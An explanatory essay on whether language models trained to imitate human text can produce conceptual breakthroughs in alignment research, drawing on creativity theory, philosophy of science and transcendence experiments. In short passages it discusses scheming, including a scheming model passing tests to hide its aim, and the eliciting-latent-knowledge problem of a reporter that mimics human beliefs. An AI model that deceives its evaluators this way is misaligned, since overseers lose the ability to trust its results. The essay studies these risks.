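# Can AI systems trained to imitate people make conceptual breakthroughs in alignment research?

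## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of human text and write text of their own. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Several plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on language models for much of this research, partly so that safety work can keep pace with the systems it studies. Whether such plans can succeed depends in part on whether a system that learned from what people have written can produce ideas that people have not had, or can only rearrange existing ones.

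### How language models learn

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word ("learn" and "-ing" can be two tokens). Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

Given the first four words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", a model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, if each word is treated as one token. A model that has learned nothing might spread its guesses evenly over 32,000 words, giving "jumps" a probability of 1 in 32,000. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calculates the natural logarithm of that number as −10.37. The model's loss on the word is the same number without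 the minus sign, 10.37. If training raises the probability of "jumps" to one half, the loss falls to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the average loss over all the text as small as possible. For a single text, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the loss in essentially this form:

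$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token.

The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Over enough text, the average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people continue such a passage in each possible way. A model straight out of pretraining is therefore close to a pure imitator, a system trained only to reproduce or predict what its human sources would produce.

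Developers then train the model in further stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on example answers, which usually come from human experts and sometimes from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly.

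### Alignment research and the hope of automating it

Some alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science. One example studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which they may one day have to do. Researchers cannot run that experiment yet, so they substitute a weak model for the people and have it teach a stronger model by showing it what the weak model considers ideal answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a score for the result, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches the best performance it could have had. Anyone with a new teaching method can run it and get a score, which is why Anthropic chose the problem. Anthropic adds that most alignment problems are much less neat.

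Other alignment research has no such number. Suppose a company must decide whether its next model is likely to be scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The LessWrong summary of a May 2026 paper on automating alignment describes a well-calibrated estimate of this probability as the goal of the whole effort. Tests provide only limited evidence, because a scheming model would have a reason to pass them. Researchers have to argue about how much each piece of evidence should count, and no further experiment settles that argument. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls work "conceptual alignment research" when experiments and formal methods do little to help evaluate it.

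*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a "core hope" that AI systems will help people understand the risks from AI, plan for them and reduce them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a version of this hope in which AI agents start with experimental work, help build the safety case for each new generation of agents, and take over the research once they outperform people at every part of it that matters.

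### The sceptical argument

The doubt about this hope can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Today's models are imitators.
2. An imitator can only recombine what its sources contain.
3. Aligning AI far more capable than people needs concepts that recombination cannot reach.
4. Plans to automate alignment research need the models to supply those concepts.

So the plans fail.

Recombination here means joining existing ideas into something new without changing the concepts that express them. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, so a critic needs to refute only one.

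The first premise describes pretraining well but fits a finished model less well, because reinforcement learning rewards outputs that work, whether or not a person would have written them. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that the later stages of training refine what the model learned from people and add little else. The loss formula can't be used to determine whether this is true, because the claim is about what training achieves.

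The second premise depends on what "contain" means. Thane Ruthenis argued for a narrow reading in *A Bear Case* (2025), saying that models memorise templates for solving problems and that newer models "just have bigger sets of templates". But a body of text also implies things that no sentence in it states. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. The researchers already knew the answer, so the model hadn't discovered anything new. Still, if "what the sources contain" includes everything that follows from them, the second premise rules out far less than it seems to, because a good deal of undiscovered science may follow from facts already in print.

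Some specialists think current methods will not be enough, which supports the third premise. In June 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, founded a nonprofit called Sequent. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, they did so because they think "alignment is not on track" and want techniques that would justify more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Their view is evidence of a gap, but it is weaker evidence that only a new concept could fill it, since years of work along known lines might also do so.

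The disagreement over the fourth premise is the most practical. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an AI able to match the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that cannot be checked. If that is right, developers can automate the checkable research first and use the resulting labour on the rest. David Demitri Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the bottleneck is turning vague worries about alignment into precise questions and choosing which questions matter. In Africa's view, AI can already help brainstorm these questions but cannot replace human judgement about whether a question captures the right worry. That difficulty would remain even if models proved inventive.

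### How the debate has moved

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, stated the sceptical view of language models unusually bluntly. Wyeth (2025) wrote in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that they "have never done anything important". Wyeth added that they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science".

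Wyeth began by contrasting this record with how much the models knew. If intelligence were a single quantity that developers could keep increasing, Wyeth argued, the models should have discovered something by then, because they had memorised more than any person could. Wyeth concluded that some separate mental function was missing, and suspected that it involved restructuring knowledge while learning. Wyeth blamed next-token prediction, and claimed in the first version of the post that it made deliberation across tokens "essentially impossible".

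A commenter objected to that explanation, pointing out that in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, what the network computes at one token stays available at later ones, so pretraining rewards computation that helps predict words much later in the text. Wyeth agreed and corrected the post, but still made the narrower claim that learning to predict text does not teach a model to choose words because they move its own reasoning forward. Another commenter asked what Wyeth would think if a model became the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics within the year. Wyeth answered that this "would completely change my mind" if the results were true and at least somewhat novel.

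Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, doubted the claim of "precisely zero". Demski had heard second-hand of a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist later searched for the idea but could not find it anywhere, even knowing the answer. In *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*, Demski (2025) asked readers to confirm the story or supply better ones. Demski thought such insights were plausible because a model trained on scattered information builds a "world-model", which may contain things that appear in no single source, and cited the Paris experiment in support.

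The early answers were weak. One reader cited an immunologist's enthusiastic report of a new idea from OpenAI's o1-pro, and another asked whether the idea had worked. Google's AI co-scientist had proposed five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, one of which matched a team's unpublished finding, but readers learned in the discussion that the team had already published a related result and given it to the system. The best example was probably FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program in which a language model wrote millions of small programs, a few of which constructed a mathematical object that specialists had been interested in. A sceptical reader called it a "very non-central example" because the model was one component of a larger search.

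When pressed on what would count, Wyeth said in one reply that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production" and that a proof of any open conjecture would meet it, provided nobody had made the conjecture up for the purpose. These are different tests, though they looked like one in early 2025. A person can prove a famous conjecture with familiar tools, or introduce a fruitful concept without proving much.

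*We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, drew a similar line that June. It called AI's existing successes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, "essentially computational". Its author would be more impressed by an idea that, once explained, lets other people understand something and build on it, but had found no example from a language model and did not expect an indisputable one soon. In late October 2025 Wyeth was still unimpressed by reports of AI proofs, saying that usually the model had merely written code to check cases, an expert had steered it heavily, the result was not really new, or nobody cared about it.

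In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Wyeth's claim of February 2025 is no longer tenable and has failed Wyeth's own test. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note from the evaluation group METR, suggests that the change may have come when developers moved from training on human text alone to reinforcement learning with checks on whether an answer is right. This possible explanation bears directly on the first premise.

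Two questions remain open: what kind of novelty these results have, and whether it carries over to alignment. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* holds that the model worked with ideas and strategies that mathematicians had already explored. On this account, the model contributed by supposing that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. A sceptic could accept this account and still maintain the second premise.

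The second point is that conceptual breakthroughs differ in how well they can be tested. Carlsmith gives the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, which was a giant conceptual breakthrough but would not count as "conceptual research" in Carlsmith's sense, because observation and mathematics could test it. A disproof in geometry can be tested in the same way, but an estimate of whether the next model is scheming mostly cannot. A model's success on testable problems therefore leaves open how well it would do on problems that are hard to test.

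## What a conceptual breakthrough is

The sceptical argument depends on a distinction between rearranging ideas and changing them. Its second premise is that imitators can only rearrange ideas, and its third is that alignment needs conceptual breakthroughs, which change them. A conceptual breakthrough is a new concept or framing that makes it possible to state or solve a class of problems and that others can build on. Creativity researchers disagree about whether breakthroughs differ from recombinations in kind or only in degree.

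### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew the distinctions that most later work uses. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea is "P-creative" (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and "H-creative" (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

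Alignment research needs H-creative ideas, because researchers can look up ideas that someone has already had. P-creativity is still good evidence of what a mind or program can do, but it is hard to establish for a language model, because the developers may not know whether the idea was already on some obscure page among the trillions of words in its training data.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, also distinguishes three ways that new ideas arise. In combinational creativity, people join familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. In exploratory creativity, they search a "conceptual space", a style of thinking, such as a chemical theory or a kind of music, with rules that determine what fits. In transformational creativity, they change or drop one of those rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Boden's standard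 example is benzene. Chemists assumed that every organic molecule was a string of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a ring opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

Boden thought transformation was within reach for computers. In 2009 she considered combination the hardest kind of creativity for them, because a program could join ideas endlessly but lacked the knowledge to tell which combinations were interesting. She thought changing rules was easier. Karl Sims had written a program that randomly altered other image-making programs, sometimes nesting one inside another, and the new images often looked nothing like the ones before them. But people had to choose which images to keep, and the program could not keep to one style long enough for anyone to develop it.

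Boden was less impressed by BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. The programmers had told BACON to look for mathematical relationships. Boden thought the real breakthrough was asking whether mathematics could describe physical events at all, and that the programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". The researcher David Demitri Africa argues that the bottleneck in alignment research is choosing the right questions. If so, the same worry applies there.

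Boden conceded that there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it. Any change to the rules, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

### Transformation as search over rules

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to make the line more precise. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, starts with a universe $U$ of all possible concepts. A set of rules $R$ marks out the conceptual space $C$ within it:

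$$C = \{x \in U : x \text{ satisfies } R\}$$

A second set of rules, $T$, describes how a particular thinker searches, and a third, $E$, determines how valuable each find is. In the benzene case, $R$ allowed only chains of carbon atoms, and $E$ measured how well a structure fit the chemical data. Kekulé changed $R$ to allow a ring but left $E$ alone. Chemists accepted the ring because it fit the data better, which was the standard they already used.

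An idea can be out of reach because the rules of the field, $R$, exclude it, or because the thinker's method, $T$, never finds it even though the rules allow it. An expert organist and a beginner both accept the rules of harmony in a Bach chorale, but only the organist can harmonise a tune well at first sight. The beginner needs a better $T$, and learning one would not change the rules. Wiggins adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether $R$ or $T$ has changed, and that changing the rules to admit one minor idea may matter less than finding a very difficult idea under the old rules.

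Rules are themselves things that one can write down, so a thinker can search among them too. Wiggins therefore describes transformation as exploration one level up:

| | Search for ideas | Search for rules |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to search | All possible concepts | All possible sets of rules |
| What limits the search | The rules of the field | Rules about what counts as a usable set of rules |
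| What makes a find valuable | It meets the field's standards | It admits a valuable idea that the old rules excluded |

Boden objected that this erases a real difference between exploration and transformation, because only transformation changes the initial rules. The two views are compatible, because a search for new rules can follow a fixed procedure while it changes the rules of the field, just as evolution produces new bodies without changing how mutation works.

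If transformation is a search, a program can in principle carry it out. Wiggins requires only that the creator be "in some sense aware" of the rules, because it has to represent them to vary them. Without that awareness, it could make a useful rule change only by chance.

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, turned the idea into instructions for language models. In the transformational version, a model lists the assumptions behind a problem, proposes different ones while keeping the essential requirements, and then looks for solutions under the new assumptions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this version did best on two of three design tasks (managing traffic on a one-lane bridge and designing an electricity tariff to reduce peak demand). On 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, a smaller model did best with the exploratory version, which kept the assumptions unchanged.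 With the transformational version, the model sometimes found a meaningful rule change but failed to work out its consequences in the final hypothesis.

Both models were weak by the standards of late 2026, and people had told them to question the assumptions. Still, a language model can evidently propose new rules. In these trials, the models struggled to work out what followed from those rules.

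How large a change looks also depends on the starting point. Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, point out that only a fixed starting point distinguishes transformation from well-prepared exploration. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the difference as one of degree, partly because search habits can confine a thinker as much as firm rules do. Almost nothing a language model produces will count as transformation if the starting point is everything its training text implies, but much more could count if the starting point is what a field currently accepts. Historians use the second standard when they judge Kekulé.

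### Blind variation and analogy

Some psychologists think that combination explains all creativity. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce ideas without knowing which will be useful, then test them and keep the good ones. Researchers still disagreed about the theory more than fifty years later, and Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blamed both sides for failing to define "creativity" and "blindness".

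Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, defines them with three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $p$, is the initial probability that the thinker produces the idea. The second, $u$, is how useful the idea turns out to be, and $v$ is how far the thinker knew this in advance. The creativity of the idea is then

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

An idea with $p = 0.2$, $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.5$ scores 0.32. Solving a familiar equation by a method that is sure to work scores 0, because the idea comes at once and its usefulness is never in doubt. "Blind" variation, which need not be random, means that $v$ is low, so the thinker has to test the idea to find out whether it is useful.

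Under this definition, sceptics have a better argument than the claim that imitators can only recombine. Pretraining pushes a model to write things about as often as people do. People are very unlikely to have the most creative ideas, so a good imitator will rarely produce them either. Repeated attempts can still produce a rare idea. If an idea has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A person or program must then pick it out from the million attempts, which is feasible when an automatic scorer can judge them but much harder when the idea is an argument about scheming.

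The psychologist Dedre Gentner explained how people can combine ideas less wastefully through analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) describes an analogy as a claim that relationships from one domain also hold in another. To compare an atom to the solar system, a person matches the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets. They then drop the properties of individual objects, such as the sun's yellowness, and keep relationships between objects, such as one revolving around another.

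Even then, only some relationships carry over. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but the analogy uses only the difference in mass. According to Gentner, this is because people prefer relationships that belong to a connected system. The laws of motion connect mass, distance, attraction and orbit, but they don't involve temperature.

An analogy between two old ideas can also produce a third that was in neither. Once someone has seen what the atom and the solar system share, they can describe both as "central force systems" and look for more examples. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people may retain the shared structure as an abstract schema, especially if it has a name.

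People are poor at finding such analogies unaided. In one study that the encyclopedia describes, participants had to argue a case by drawing on films they had seen. About 70% used a relevant film when its surface details resembled the case, but only 30% did when just the underlying structure matched. Models might do better because their training data covers far more domains than any person has read about. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 35 models tested scored higher than people at finding associations, analogies and blends.

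### How concepts change in science

Thomas Kuhn's 1962 account of scientific revolutions gives a reason why scientists change the rules. Most of the time, in Kuhn's view, scientists do "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they take for granted. Results that do not fit the framework accumulate until some scientists go back to arguing about fundamentals. A revolution occurs if the field then adopts a new framework. The change may be "noncumulative" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Revolutions*), meaning that the new concepts do not simply add to the old ones.

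On this account, a machine would need, besides ideas, contact with results that the framework cannot explain and a way to recognise when to stop patching the framework. Text written during normal science mostly shows researchers patching it.

The philosopher Paul Thagard divided conceptual change into nine degrees, ordered roughly by severity. His examples, reproduced in ISSS's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, include splitting one kind of thing into two, linking two kinds under a new heading, and adding new parts to a concept, as physicists did when they discovered subatomic particles. Bozdag and De Benedetto built a formal model that represents eight of the nine degrees as changes to the structure of a conceptual system. They left out the most radical, "tree switching", in which the whole structure gets a new interpretation. Much conceptual change therefore consists of edits that a program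 could make, but sceptics may have tree switching in mind.

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, combine Boden's rules with Kuhn's revolutions in a graph. Each node is a constraint on what counts as an acceptable idea in a field, and an arrow runs from each constraint to any other that it depends on. Axioms are the nodes that depend on nothing. A node's transformative potential is the number of nodes that depend on it, directly or through others:

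$$T(v) = |\text{depends}(v)|$$

The paper proves that the node with the highest potential is always an axiom, provided the graph contains at least one constraint that is not an axiom. Any such constraint $r$ depends on some other node $w$, and everything that depends on $r$ also depends on $w$. Counting $r$ itself, $w$ has at least one more dependent than $r$, so $r$ cannot have the highest potential.

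In Newtonian physics, for example, the formula for momentum, $p = mv$, depends on the assumption that time and space are absolute. When Einstein replaced that assumption in the special theory of relativity, the formula became

$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the correction is about half a percent, and at nine-tenths it more than doubles the momentum.

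The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it measures how much a change would disturb but not whether the change would be an improvement. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a language model could use such a graph to look for transformative ideas. The graph would show the model where to look, but judging by history, it is harder to recognize an improvement. In 1733 the mathematician Giovanni Saccheri assumed that Euclid's parallel postulate was false and derived many theorems of what is now called hyperbolic geometry. He was hoping for a contradiction and, on finding only strange results, rejected them. Mathematicians took about another century to accept the same assumption as the basis of a geometry in its own right.

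### Two hard cases

Einstein's general theory of relativity is a standard example of a revolution, yet historians can list its parts. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces of any number of dimensions in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed the calculus for them by 1900. In 1907 Einstein contributed the principle that a person in free fall cannot feel gravity, so that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. This principle drew on something physicists had known since Newton, that all bodies fall at the same rate, but Einstein treated that apparent coincidence as a premise. In 1912 the mathematician Marcel Grossmann directed him to Riemann's geometry, and by the end of 1915 Einstein had equations in which matter curves spacetime and falling bodies follow the straightest available paths.

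General relativity was a combination, since it joined existing geometry to a physical principle. It was also a transformation, because gravity is not a force in the theory. Boden's categories overlap in this case, so identifying the ideas that went into a theory does not show that nothing fundamental changed.

Alignment research has its own concepts, though none as grand. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might fool the cameras in a way that the AI understands but its owners do not. The owners want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the AI knows, such as whether the diamond is still there.

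The difficulty is that two reporters could give the same answers throughout training. One translates what the AI knows, and the other works out what a person watching the camera footage would believe. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and in those cases people cannot supply correct training answers.

Every ingredient of the concept already existed. Statisticians had long worked with latent variables, quantities that a model infers but nobody observes. Alignment researchers already worried about AI systems that tamper with their sensors, and training on human answers was routine. The three researchers added the contrast between the two reporters, which turned a vague worry about deception into a question about what training can distinguish. Others then worked on versions of the question. In 2022, for example, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a language model's knowledge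 in its internal activity without using human answers. The original problem remains unsolved in its general form, so the concept has so far been valuable for the questions it allowed people to ask.

### Whether "mere recombination" survives

Thagard analysed 100 major discoveries and 100 major inventions, and Simonton reports that every one could be broken down into a combination of earlier ideas. Simonton says the same of discoveries that Boden would call transformational, including special relativity.

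This creates a problem for the sceptical argument. If "recombination" means making something out of older parts, then relativity is a recombination, and the second premise no longer rules out anything of interest. The third premise would also be doubtful, since no known idea is more than a recombination in that sense. If the word means joining ideas without changing the concepts that express them, relativity is not a recombination. But then the sceptic still has to show that imitators cannot change concepts, and the fact that their ideas have sources does not show this.

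The best reply is that the parts don't determine which of them to combine or what new vocabulary to introduce. A field with 10,000 ideas has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion possible triples, nearly all of them worthless. Riemann's geometry was in print for half a century before anyone used it to explain gravity. Likewise, someone could know the statistics of latent variables without thinking to distinguish an honest reporter from one that imitates human beliefs.

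This reply is right about where the difficulty lies, but it changes the sceptic's claim to one about whether a model can choose well among combinations and recognise when one deserves a name. In Wiggins's terms, this depends on the model's search method and its evaluation, and experiments can provide evidence about both. Learning from human text does not settle the question, because Einstein also learned physics from other people's work.

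### The argument that AI agents cannot transform a field

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026), Franceschelli and Musolesi defend a more specific version of the sceptical view. They grant that language-model agents, systems that let a model plan and use tools over many steps, produce new, surprising and valuable work of the combinational and exploratory kinds, but argue that these agents "cannot approach transformational creativity". They also think agents lack motivation, intention and lasting learning from experience, which they consider necessary for *being* creative. For alignment research, the agents' output matters more than whether they are creative in this sense, although a failure to learn from experience could limit the output too.

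They first argue that a model keeps to the norms of the domain because it predicts what is likely to follow, unless fine-tuning has pushed it away from "the learned human model". That exception is large, because developers of leading models now routinely use reinforcement learning. A likely next step can also be unconventional. If the prompt asks for a change of assumptions, as in the experiments by Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, the likely continuation is to propose one.

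The next premise is that agents mostly use tools that people designed around existing ideas, which would keep the agents inside the existing space. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that some agents write their own tools, but argue that a model of human language produces those tools too, so the agents remain subject to "the same human limits". But those limits don't rule out conceptual breakthroughs, since people invented non-Euclidean geometry and relativity within them, using human language and notation. A language model makes some sentences much more probable than others, but it can still write the sentences that state a revolutionary theory.

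Their strongest premise is their finding that the work of current agents contains no "hyperpolation" and no invention of new explanatory laws to fit puzzling evidence. They distinguish interpolation, which looks between known examples, and extrapolation, which looks beyond them, from hyperpolation, which leaves the dimensions of the examples. Someone who has seen only points on a flat sheet would be hyperpolating if they thought of a point above it. GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions, finding a pattern and proposing the general case, which they reasonably classify as extrapolation.

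The lack of any recorded case up to April 2026 is better evidence that AI systems have not made such a breakthrough than that they cannot. The paper calls testing for transformational creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem, and suggests that people may recognise it only when an agent does something like inventing a new geometry or programming paradigm. According to the paper, many of the present limits could also be overcome within years. The paper gives good grounds for requiring more from an AI system than a correct new result, but it does not establish the second premise.

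### Three working criteria

Nobody can reliably tell a transformation from a very good search by inspecting how an idea arose. It is therefore more practical to judge the idea itself, using the same standard for people and machines.

**A new concept.** The work introduces a term, distinction or framing that the field did not have, and the concept lets people pose or solve problems that they had not managed to pose or solve without it. The contrast between the two reporters qualifies. A new word alone is not enough, because authors can coin words freely and a reader can always replace a word with its definition. A proof that answers a famous question entirely in familiar terms also does not qualify, however difficult it was to find.

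**Reach.** The concept helps with problems other than the one that prompted it. Kekulé proposed the ring structure to explain benzene, and it came to organise a whole branch of chemistry. General relativity began with gravity and acceleration and led to black holes and the expanding universe. A device that works in only one proof lacks this reach, however ingenious it is.

**Uptake by others.** Other researchers use the concept in their own work, which is stronger evidence of a breakthrough than praise. Uptake matters because a field shares its rules, so a new rule proposed by one thinker changes the field only when others adopt it. This can take a long time. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were not recognized for more than a third of a century, so a lack of uptake is weak evidence against an AI result that is only a few months old.

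## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that an imitator can only recombine what its sources contain. This is easiest to test on systems trained only to predict, without reinforcement learning. Some of these systems outperform every source they learned from, and some produce true statements that were not in their training data. Systems that have produced a new concept are much harder to find.

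### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model given 8633 has to factor it to predict the next number, and factoring becomes far harder than multiplying as the numbers grow.

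Much ordinary text has the same property, because it records results that the writer did not have to work out. Chemists learn how an experiment turned out by running it, but a model has to predict the results section of their paper from the sections before it. If the model can only guess between two equally likely outcomes, its loss on the word that reports the outcome is 0.69. If it understands the chemistry well enough to give the right outcome a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Predicting human mistakes can also take more than human ability. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors they will make, and who can play those errors without being prone to them herself.

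Pretraining therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. One commenter who thought Yudkowsky's reasoning was faulty still accepted this conclusion. The commenters' main objection was that the conclusion is about the training task, while the title makes a claim about the trained model. A network has a limited size and does a limited amount of computation for each token, so the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of the score the network will reach. The model also has an easier way to lower its loss when a paper appears in the training data several times, because it can memorise the result without understanding any chemistry.

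Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that a person is a predictor of the next sensation in the same sense that a language model is a next-token predictor. The description fits what the system learned to do but leaves open how it thinks. This removes one common reason for believing the second premise but doesn't show that it is false.

A model may also be more capable of predicting text than its own writing shows. If a perfect predictor of human text chooses each word with the probability it has calculated, it will write as people do, errors included. To get better work from it, someone has to use its predictions differently.

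### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a simple way to do this. They use "transcendence" for cases in which a model outperforms every expert whose behaviour it learned to imitate. They first proved that plain imitation cannot achieve it. Suppose $k$ chess players each contribute equally to the training data, and $f_i$ describes how often player $i$ makes each move in each position. A perfect imitator learns the average of the players, $\bar f$. If $R$ is the average quality of the moves, then

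$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the imitator plays no better than the best player.

The result changes if the model favours its likeliest moves. Language models have a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which in its usual form replaces each probability $p(y)$ with

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

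At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always chooses the likeliest option.

Suppose every player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six errors, so each error has a probability of 10%. A model that samples from these probabilities is right 40% of the time, like the players. A model that always takes the most likely move is always right. But if the players make one particular mistake more often than they find the best move, the second model is always wrong. In the last column of this table, the players still find the best move 40% of the time, but they choose one tempting blunder 45% of the time and three other errors 5% of the time each.

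| Temperature | Best move, with errors spread evenly | Best move, with a shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature works like a majority vote, so it removes errors that differ from player to player and entrenches those that most players share.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers of 50 million parameters on chess games from a public archive of about a billion. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, without the board or the rules. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

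At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This is a large gain over the best players in the 1000 group, since a player rated 500 points higher can expect to score about 95%. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a careless move would have badly hurt the player's chances. For the model trained on the weakest players, low temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%.

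The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because its training data was not diverse enough. In positions common enough to measure, stronger players' moves varied less, so a vote had less random error to cancel. They write that a 1000-rated player may be "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one.

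These results refute the claim that an imitator can never outperform its sources, but they give little reason to expect conceptual breakthroughs. In the worked example, the best move was already the players' most common choice. Zhang and colleagues say their work offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Low temperature may even make breakthroughs less likely, because it favors the most common answer and a new concept usually begins as a minority view. Before Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, a majority vote among chemists would have chosen a chain of carbon atoms, however many chemists voted.

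### Ways to exceed the sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can do better than its sources. The first is majority voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In the second, skill selection, the model learns which sources to follow on which topics, so it can answer legal questions like a lawyer and questions about codes like a cryptographer. In the third, skill generalization, it combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

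Abreu and colleagues tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. They replaced the names in a large network of real facts with invented ones, so that a model could not have learned the answers earlier. Each expert knew some of the facts and, in the tests of denoising and selection, was wrong about the rest.

In the denoising experiment, a model trained on 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts made different errors. In the selection experiment, the facts were divided into 5,000 subject areas, and each expert knew as little as 1% of the total. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, provided the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Selection fails when the people who write most about a topic are no more likely than others to be right about it.

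The generalization test used questions that required two facts from different experts. If one expert knows which country a river flows through and another knows who governs that country, a model trained on text from both might be able to identify who governs the country the river flows through. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on millions of paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it 80,000 two-step facts, each of which a single expert could have supplied.

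The model answered nearly all single-fact questions, but only 34% of the two-step questions that required different experts. Shortcuts based on which names often appear together would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, naming the country before the governor, it scored over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that the task then requires selection rather than generalization, because some expert knew the answer to each step.

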